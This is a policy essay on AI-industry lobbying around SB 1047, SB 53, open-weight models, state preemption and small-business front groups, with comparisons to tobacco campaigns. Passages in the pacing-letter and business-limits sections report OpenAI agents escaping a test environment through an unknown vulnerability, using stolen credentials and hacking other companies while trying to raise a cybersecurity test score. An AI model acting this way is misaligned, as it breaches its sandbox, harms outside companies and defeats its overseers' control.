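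### What SB 1047 required

Developers first mobilized in large numbers in 2024, against a California bill, SB 1047. Its author, the San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener, wanted companies to test the most powerful models for catastrophic risks. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a new model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The largest models of the time had used about a tenth as many operations.

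Before training such a model, a developer would have needed protections against theft, a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked its compliance every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost ($10 million for a $100 million model), and up to 30 percent for later violations.

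### The investors' campaign

The bill passed the state Senate 32–1 in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Trade groups for the largest technology companies had opposed it from the beginning, but startups became vocal only around that time.

Investors did much of the organizing. Y Combinator, which funds and advises young startups, wrote an open letter to lawmakers that more than 130 founders signed, according to The Markup (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published its own letter and discussed the bill, SB 1047, on its podcast. *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) is an edited version of that conversation, in which one of the firm's partners told founders and engineers to read the bill, call their Assembly member and post about it on Twitter.

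RJ Reynolds had also told smokers whom to call, but the investors ran their campaign in their own names. Andreessen Horowitz said that it had money in nearly 100 AI companies. The firm had much the same interests as the founders it was addressing, since it made money when their companies did well, whereas Philip Morris had less in common with the restaurant owners.

Some developers organized themselves. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that engineers sympathetic to "effective accelerationism", a movement that opposes slowing AI down, tried to rally others against the bill.

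### Could founders have gone to prison?

Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about what a model could do would not have been perjury.

Wiener was right, but the draft at the time did require companies to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk and might face prosecution for leaving something out. Companies could reasonably worry about the legal fees, but executives had little reason to expect prison. The legislature removed the perjury provision in August.

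Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill would cover startups because many had raised more than $100 million. But few startups spent that much on computing power for one model.

The firm had a better point about fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data. The draft made fine-tuners responsible for the resulting model if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but it set no minimum cost. However, if 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would have cost about $30 million, far more than most startups could afford. The August amendments added a $10 million minimum anyway.

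Andreessen Horowitz then claimed that at least three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold. This was a mistake, because the companies had trained those models from scratch, and the threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. No such model was yet available.

Midha went further and told founders that they would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for the harms listed in the bill. The draft required "reasonable assurance", and the final version required "reasonable care". Brookings, a think tank, listed four significant subjects of misrepresentation: the required level of confidence, perjury, the shutdown rule and the bill's scope.

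### The fear of losing open models

Developers had better reason to worry about open models, whose weights anyone can download, modify and run. Many feared that a company could not publish a model if it had to be able to shut down every copy. Legislators responded in June by limiting the shutdown rule to copies the company controlled.

They did not fully solve a second problem. A company that published a model's weights would still have had to take reasonable care over what strangers' modified copies could do, unless a stranger fine-tuned the model enough to become responsible instead. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis that strongly favored the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a company could do this. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The original developer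 would have been responsible for changes made with up to nearly a third of the computing power needed to reach the bill's main threshold.

Only a very large company could have trained an open model of that size, but the bill would also have affected smaller developers. In a letter from the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren warned that bigger companies might stop giving away their models, which were the only advanced models small firms had. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), one group feared that the bill could freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level.

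Developers objected to a freeze even though they would have kept every open model they already had, which sets them apart from most chatbot users. Those who build products on open models can guess fairly well what the next release will be worth, and may have promised customers something that depends on it.

Investors therefore did most of the visible organizing and made some of the false claims, but they did not invent the fear of losing open models. Y Combinator's letter cannot show how many founders would have acted on their own, since signing takes a minute and few founders want to disappoint their investors. The committee's doubts are better evidence that the developers had a real complaint.

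### Why Newsom vetoed it

The campaign won amendments but did not stop the bill in the legislature. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that the Assembly passed it 49–15 in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

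In his veto message, Newsom complained that the bill exempted small developers, whom the founders had said it would hurt. He did not mention prison, perjury or open models. Still, he began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against holding back innovation. Prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill. The founders probably made the veto easier to defend, but Newsom might have vetoed the bill without them.

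Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Its most demanding rules apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It has no shutdown requirement, and it does not hold a company responsible for changes others make to its open model.

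Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the opposition was much milder. The change suggests that founders and open-model developers had objected mainly to burdens they thought they would bear themselves. But SB 53 also required much less of the largest companies, so those companies had less reason to look for allies.

### Open weights and the federal bills of 2026

The next big campaign came from much larger companies. On July 24, 2026, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft asked policymakers to support open-weight models (Fortune, 2026). Their letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), had more than 270 signatories by August 3, including Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Meta, Google, OpenAI and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own models.

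The letter acknowledged that nobody can recall a model's weights after release, but asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Nvidia sells chips to companies that run such models and Microsoft rents them computers, so both had a commercial reason to sign. Hugging Face had more at stake because its business is largely built on hosting open models.

Anthropic did not sign. Willison (2026) quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", although it wanted a crackdown on companies that copy closed models' abilities on an industrial scale.

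Many American startups already rely on open models from China. A July letter from Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80 percent of them build applications on Chinese models. That figure comes from a single report and may be too high. But if it is roughly right, a ban on using Chinese models would immediately hurt far more startups than a limit on the largest American training runs would.

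Ideas that had caused alarm in 2024 had become much more respectable in Congress. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October, in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of a powerful House committee, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Two House Democrats were planning a bill to let the government shut models down, and another proposal would have banned artificial superintelligence.

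Much of the argument was over preemption, which cigarette companies had also pursued. Many Democrats rejected the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, because it would have overridden state laws. The publication Transformer reported that by December a revised version left stronger state laws in place. A startup has an honest reason to want one national rule, since it can't easily hire lawyers for 50 states. But a weak national rule that blocked stronger state laws would help the largest laboratories even more.

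### A right to compute

Montana passed a law protecting computer owners. The governor signed the bill, sponsored by Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov, on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*.

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows state and local governments to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only when this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts use a similar test for laws that limit fundamental rights, and governments often fail it. The act's broad definition of computing resources covers data centers as well as laptops.

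The act still lets the state regulate to serve compelling interests. Those it lists include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and stopping nuisances from data centers. Preventing mass deaths would surely qualify too, so a dispute over a training limit would probably depend on whether a narrower rule could prevent them. The act does not override federal law. A later Montana legislature could repeal it, although, according to the act, the right already follows from the state constitution.

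Zolnikov's bill originally required a way to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure. The final version requires only a risk management policy, which the operator writes after putting the system into use.

Montana's act resembles the state laws that stopped employers from refusing to hire smokers, because both protect something lawful that people do with their own property. Unlike those laws, it protects computer owners from the government rather than from private employers. It also works somewhat like preemption, since it makes new restrictions harder for cities and state agencies to defend.

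Montana's act applies the same test to running a program on a home computer and to training a frontier model in a large data center. Running a program at home is usually as harmless to others as smoking at home was to coworkers. Training a frontier model is more like smoking in a restaurant, because it could endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

### Laboratory staff and the pacing letter

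On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 within a week. The signers asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by SmarterX. They worried that AI systems increasingly do the work of AI researchers and could speed up progress beyond anyone's control.

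A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training. Sam Altman later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

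The letter had support from management at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies issued statements of support. The signers asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown, so they gave up little by making the request. They were also a small share of the companies' total staff, since Google alone employs well over 100,000 people, most of whom do not build frontier models.

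Even so, the letter is awkward for any company that might want its staff to campaign against limits. Employees had also pressed for restrictions their companies might not welcome. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

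The best-known opposition to regulation from inside a laboratory has come from OpenAI executive Greg Brockman, whose personal donations to Leading the Future are very different from a staff campaign.

Cigarette companies enlisted employees in their campaigns, with mixed results. Factory workers had good reason to worry that they would lose their jobs if sales fell, but FOREST's membership drive among tobacco workers failed. An AI researcher whose project is canceled because of a training limit can probably find other well-paid work, perhaps making existing models safer or cheaper to run.

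Laboratory staff still depend on their employers. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them said it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, while OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about criticizing the company. Some signers of the pacing letter may also be less willing to support a specific limit if it lowers the value of their shares.

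### Who would lose from a limit on the largest training runs

A rule aimed only at the largest training runs would directly restrict the few companies that can afford them. Their investors would also lose, and chipmakers might too. Most startups could still train small models and fine-tune existing ones. Startups that build on the leading laboratories' models would wait longer for better ones, but some would gain time before a stronger model made their product unnecessary.

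Open-model builders might even gain ground, because a company whose models were still below the limit could keep improving them while the leading laboratories could not advance. Anyone building on those models would also benefit. Companies that train open models large enough to reach the limit would lose, as would developers counting on them for stronger models. If the rule also restricted the release of weights, or made publishers responsible for every modified copy, many more developers would have reason to oppose it.

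The largest laboratories are too few to look like a popular movement, so they would want startups on their side. SB 1047 showed how easily founders can come to believe that a rule meant for the largest developers will apply to them too. That would be harder to argue if the law itself covered only models above a high training cost. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and a dangerous model might eventually cost less than the minimum. The Assembly committee foresaw this problem in 2024 and noted that the legislature might then have to change the law.

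## Businesses that depend on AI

Far more businesses use AI than build it. A bag maker in Virginia edits her product photographs with it, and a manufacturer uses it to turn old paper forms into spreadsheets. Cigarette makers funded restaurant associations that fought smoking bans, and AI companies could seek similar help from owners like these. Restaurant owners were good allies because they feared for their own income and council members knew them. It is much less clear that a bag maker would fear a limit on frontier AI.

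### A small-business group with Google and Amazon behind it

Among technology companies, the nearest equivalent to a tobacco-era front group is the Connected Commerce Council (3C), which started in Washington in 2018 and calls itself a voice for small business. Campaign for Accountability's *CfA Releases New Report Showing Connected Commerce Council is Big Tech's Latest* (2019) reported that Amazon, Facebook, Google and the payments company Square gave 3C "general support", and that 3C's president had previously led a Google-funded trade group. In its first year, 3C met more than 50 members of Congress. Campaign for Accountability was hardly neutral, since it runs a project that scrutinizes Google, but 3C itself had named the four companies as partners.

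Small businesses can join 3C for free, so they do not fund its lobbying through dues. According to Legis1, 3C paid one lobbying firm $500,000 between May 2022 and January 2026 for work on antitrust.

In 2022, 3C opposed bills in Congress to curb the power of the largest technology companies. It had listed about 5,000 small businesses as members on its website. When Politico contacted 70 of them, 61 said they were not members, and many did not know the group, according to Techdirt's *Amazon, Google Busted Faking Small Business Opposition To Antitrust Reform*. Fight for the Future (2022), which campaigned for the bills, put the number of businesses called at almost 200. Even if that is right, at least 30 percent of the businesses called said they were not members.

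3C's executive director, Rob Retzlaff, replied that every business on the list had signed up for at least one thing, such as an event, an email list or the group's free resources, according to the Washington Examiner's *Smaller tech firms advocate bipartisan antitrust bills by bashing Big Tech*. That may well be true, but an owner who attends a free workshop on online advertising has not agreed to oppose an antitrust bill. The National Smokers Alliance recruited people in bars, but they knew they were joining a smokers' group.

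Representative Ken Buck, a sponsor of the legislation, said the technology companies' lobbying "would have embarrassed Big Tobacco in its heyday". The comparison is fair on membership but too harsh on secrecy, because 3C named its corporate partners, while RJ Reynolds never put its name to Get Government Off Our Back. The main bills against the platforms never reached a floor vote, but Amazon and Google were also lobbying in their own names, so 3C's contribution to that result is unknown.

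3C has some genuine supporters, though it seems to have a few willing spokespeople and a long mailing list. Stella Crewse, who runs a plumbing company, sat on its board, and other owners have spoken for it in public. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* describes them as a "hand-picked group" that technology companies use to amplify their positions.

### Google's quiet campaign against AB 566

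In April 2025 Google emailed small business owners asking them to sign a petition against a California privacy bill, AB 566. The bill required web browsers to let people automatically tell every website they visit not to sell or share their personal information. Google makes Chrome, the most widely used browser, and earns much of its money from advertising that relies on such information.

The petition carried 3C's name instead of Google's, and Google took no public position on the bill. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, who wrote the bill, learned of the emails from a reporter working on The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially*. Google reported no payments to 3C for lobbying in California that year, but it reported paying almost $100,000 to the California Chamber of Commerce, which led the public opposition.

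Google's emails did not persuade everyone. Navah Hopkins, a business owner in Rhode Island, said the company was "intentionally misleading people" into thinking they would lose its advertising tools. Bianca Blomquist of the advocacy group Small Business Majority was also skeptical, and said small business owners often take sides on bills without understanding them. She had received a similar email in 2024 because she was on the mailing list for Google's free training program.

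In July 2025, the Connected Commerce Council (3C) said that more than 500 owners had spoken out against the bill and other digital rules (*Press Releases*). Lowenthal said his office had received no signatures and had not heard from small business owners. Both statements could be accurate if the owners signed a petition that nobody delivered to him.

In August, 3C held a press conference with two California business owners. One of them, Michelle Mak, who sells baby products, worried that a customer who wanted to stop her weekly emails might also stop receiving her discounts. Her concern seems sincere, but the text in CalMatters' *AB 566* (2025) covers a signal against the "sale and sharing" of personal information, which would not stop her from emailing her own customers. Her complaint about targeted advertising was stronger, because the signal could make those ads less effective.

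Lowenthal amended the bill in September to take effect in 2027 and to protect browser makers from liability if a website ignored the signal. Both changes helped Google, although Lowenthal credited only "colleagues and stakeholders". An earlier amendment had dropped phone operating systems from the bill. Governor Newsom had said he vetoed a similar bill in 2024 because it covered them.

The Senate passed AB 566 by 31–7 and the Assembly by 57–3. 3C asked Newsom on September 30 to veto it, but he signed it eight days later. Google may have gained a delay and some legal protection, but its small-business allies failed to stop the bill.

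Google offered free training, kept the email addresses and later used them to recruit opponents of a bill. The bill did not concern frontier AI, but the same method would work for an AI campaign. In October 2026, the Connected Commerce Council (3C) held an evening event in Chicago where small-business owners first learned how to use AI and then discussed how their experiences should shape policy, according to its *3C Brings Chicago Small Businesses Together for AI Workshop and Advocacy Conversation* (2026).

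### What "AI at Work" asks for

3C's AI campaign for 2026 sets out five guidelines. The first and most specific is a single national framework that would override state AI laws. The others call for rules proportionate to actual risks, rules that can change with the technology, simple compliance guidance, and protection for small businesses' ability to use AI tools.

The Connected Commerce Council's *AI at Work* illustrates these guidelines with real businesses. Sarah Wells, the Virginia maker of breast pump bags, uses AI for photographs, product listings and customer service. Two of the three AI tools in her profile come from Google and Amazon. Angel Rodriguez, an Army veteran who trains security guards in Nashville, says AI does work that used to require a much larger team. He also appears in the Council's *Affordable AI Brings 24/7 Compliance to a Veteran-Owned Business* (2026).

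Their enthusiasm is believable, but a training limit would not affect the tools they praise, and none of the five guidelines mentions such a limit. 3C's other work in 2026 was also about how businesses use data. It opposed AB 2564, a California bill to restrict the use of data in setting prices, and welcomed the bill's failure (Connected Commerce Council, *California Small Businesses Breathe Sigh of Relief at Failure of Bill*, 2026).

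Google and Amazon both build large AI models, so they might one day want 3C to oppose limits on frontier models. If 3C did, its members would be defending a product they had never used.

### The Chamber of Commerce and the big corporate users

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, makes a similar case under its own name. In the fall of 2026, members of its Small Business Council visited House and Senate offices to describe how AI helped them. They asked for a national framework instead of "50 different rules" and for policies that keep AI accessible to small businesses, according to the Chamber's *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill* (2026).

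Traci Tapani of Wyoming Machine said she had used AI to turn a scanned shipping form into a spreadsheet in about a minute, a job that would have taken an hour by hand. Michael Canty said his company, Alloy Precision Technologies, used AI in every department.

The Chamber also has ties to Google, whose philanthropic arm supports the Chamber's free AI courses. The courses aim to reach 40,000 small businesses (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). Members of Congress should know about this support when the Chamber speaks for small businesses that use AI, though it does not make the visiting owners insincere, and there is no sign that the Chamber has used the courses to recruit lobbyists.

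In November, seven much larger companies announced that they had formed America's AI Deployer Council: FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. They complained that businesses using AI had "so far been left out of the conversation" (Mills, 2026, *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*). These companies can pay for their own lobbyists without money from Google or OpenAI.

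An adviser to the council, John Bailey, raised two problems that do concern frontier AI. AI companies have to report safety incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models. And if a safety incident led to a sudden "kill switch", the shutdown could create new dangers for companies that had built the model into critical systems.

| Campaign | Request | Does it concern frontier AI? |
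|---|---|---|
| 3C, "AI at Work" | One national framework that overrides state AI laws, with light and flexible rules | Only indirectly, if the framework also overrides state laws on frontier models |
| U.S. Chamber's visits to Congress | One national framework, and policies that keep AI accessible | Only indirectly, for the same reason |
| AI Deployer Council | A bigger role in AI policy, with concerns about incident reports and sudden shutdowns | Partly, because it worries about losing models already in use |

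Addressing Bailey's complaint about incident reports would lead AI companies to disclose more, which is very different from what the restaurants wanted on smoking. His worry about shutdowns is more similar to the restaurants' position. A bank that loses a model overnight may have to rebuild part of its operations, and its objections would influence Congress more than a large number of calls from ChatGPT users.

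A legislator could reduce this opposition by requiring more safety tests before release, because problems found then would cost airlines and banks much less. Giving businesses advance notice and a replacement would also help, as it would with ChatGPT users, though an emergency might leave no time for either.

### One rulebook or fifty

The Connected Commerce Council (3C) and the Chamber both argue that a "patchwork" of state laws will hurt small businesses. An online shop that sells in all 50 states has the same trouble with legal costs as a startup. In a 2025 statement, 3C warned that different thresholds and audit requirements would make AI "too complex, costly, and legally risky" for small businesses. According to TechInformed, the Chamber made much the same argument to a House subcommittee in June 2026, citing its own research on owners' fears of lawsuits and compliance costs.

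These groups often support the argument with large numbers. 3C counts more than 1,000 state and local AI bills in 2025 and nearly 100 laws in 38 states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counts 131 laws. But most of the bills failed, and many AI laws, such as those on fake videos of politicians, have nothing to do with running a shop. A better measure would be how many laws a typical small business has to follow and how much it spends complying with them.

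CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. About 94 percent of the saving therefore depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much faster adoption would add to the economy.

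The call for a single set of national AI rules resembles the tobacco industry's accommodation campaign. In both, businesses accept moderate rules if the rules apply everywhere and replace stricter local ones. Philip Morris's Proposition 188, for example, would have replaced stricter local smoking rules in California with a statewide law.

Businesses that depend on AI have a stronger argument for uniform rules than restaurants had. A restaurant follows only its own town's smoking rules, so a different rule 20 miles away adds no paperwork, but an online business may have to follow several states' rules at once. Restaurant owners mainly feared losing customers to the next town, which was a reason to want the same rule everywhere but not a reason to want a weak rule. A strict national rule could likewise satisfy a small business that has trouble following different state rules, as long as it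 was clear and inexpensive to follow.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised the order, saying that fragmented state laws could deprive small businesses of tools they need, and asked Congress to make a national policy permanent.

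In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". The National Governors Association's *In Summary* says the standard would leave states some authority over general laws, the location of infrastructure and their own use of AI. A coalition later opposed a separate draft, the Great American AI Act, although it liked some parts, including transparency from the largest developers. In Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, the coalition argued that Congress could pass those parts separately and should not have to "buy" them with concessions. Health groups had faced a similar choice whenever a mild smoking bill came with preemption.

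Frontier preemption has little to do with small businesses. For example, the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July, covered only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its preemption clause would have stopped states from adding obligations for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but it would not have reduced the number of rules a bakery or shoe store has to follow.

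On November 19 Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, announced the revision that would leave stricter state laws in force. The largest laboratories would still face different rules in different states, but they can afford lawyers to handle them. Legislators could help small businesses by setting one national rule on hiring software or automated pricing, and still let states regulate frontier developers.

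National rules for the laboratories may be a good idea for other reasons. A dangerous model in one state can harm people in all the others, and a single capable regulator may test models better than 50 small ones. Both arguments depend on the national rule being strong, so they don't support replacing state laws with a weak rule or with none.

### How much do businesses rely on AI?

Advocates' surveys suggest that limits on AI would badly hurt small businesses. In the Connected Commerce Council's *New Study Reveals Small-Business Enthusiasm for AI* (2026), which surveyed more than 4,000 business leaders, 53 percent called AI tools critical to their success. In the Chamber's survey, 78 percent of users said that limiting their access would slow their growth, and 75 percent said it would hurt their profits.

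The most alarming figure, 3C's report that 59 percent of small and medium-sized businesses would have to abandon AI tools if costs or regulatory burdens increased, is also the least convincing. In its "AI at Work" campaign, 3C says that only 53 percent of small businesses have adopted such tools. Together, the figures would mean that more businesses would give up AI than use it. They may come from different surveys, or the 59 percent may include only users, but 3C does not explain this in its announcement. It also does not say how large an increase the owners had in mind, or separate higher costs from regulation.

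The Census Bureau, which neither sells AI nor lobbies, found much lower use. In mid-2025, around 9 percent of American businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. When the bureau broadened the question later that year to cover any part of the business, the share rose to between one in six and one in five. Use has surely grown since then, and these figures include many very small businesses. Even so, the gap is a good reason to treat 3C's 53 percent as a claim by an interested party.

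Adoption is also a poor measure of dependence. Tapani would lose most of an hour if she had to retype a form, while a customer service company built around a chatbot might lose its whole business. The surveys do not include a question about what owners would lose if AI were frozen at its current level, which is what matters for a limit on training. Most of the uses that owners described to Congress work well with existing models.

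Like ChatGPT users, most small businesses therefore have less to fear from a training limit than from higher prices or a sudden shutdown.

### Businesses that might want limits

Some businesses could gain from a limit, including those that more capable models could attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and other companies during the escape disclosed in July 2026. Fortune reported that the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability and then used stolen credentials. Hugging Face was a target only because it kept valuable files online, as thousands of other companies do.

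A limit on training could delay models that are even better at breaking into computer systems. Hugging Face would still have mixed interests, because a limit on open models could hurt its business. Companies also use AI to defend themselves. Chris Barber, who runs a technology support firm, told lawmakers during the Chamber's visit that AI had been instrumental in protecting his customers from hackers. A limit therefore helps these companies only if stronger models would help attackers more than defenders, which is uncertain and may change as the technology develops.

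Other businesses might welcome limits on AI because it competes with them. Wells now uses AI to edit photographs that she might once have sent to a retoucher. Canty's company uses it for grant writing and recruitment, which outside firms also sell. These suppliers lose sales through some of the time savings that impressed Congress.

A training limit would mainly protect businesses that the next models might replace, such as a consulting firm whose clients still need its experts. It would not bring back work that current models already do. Consulting partners might not recognize the threat from the next models in time to lobby for a limit, and many of them use AI every day to keep their firms' costs down.

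Technology companies' customers and competitors have organized for regulation before. In 2022 Spotify, Yelp and several small-business groups supported the antitrust bills that 3C opposed. They knew which companies were hurting them and what they wanted Congress to do. Businesses that might gain from limits on frontier AI would find it harder to organize, because nobody has yet built the model they would be opposing.
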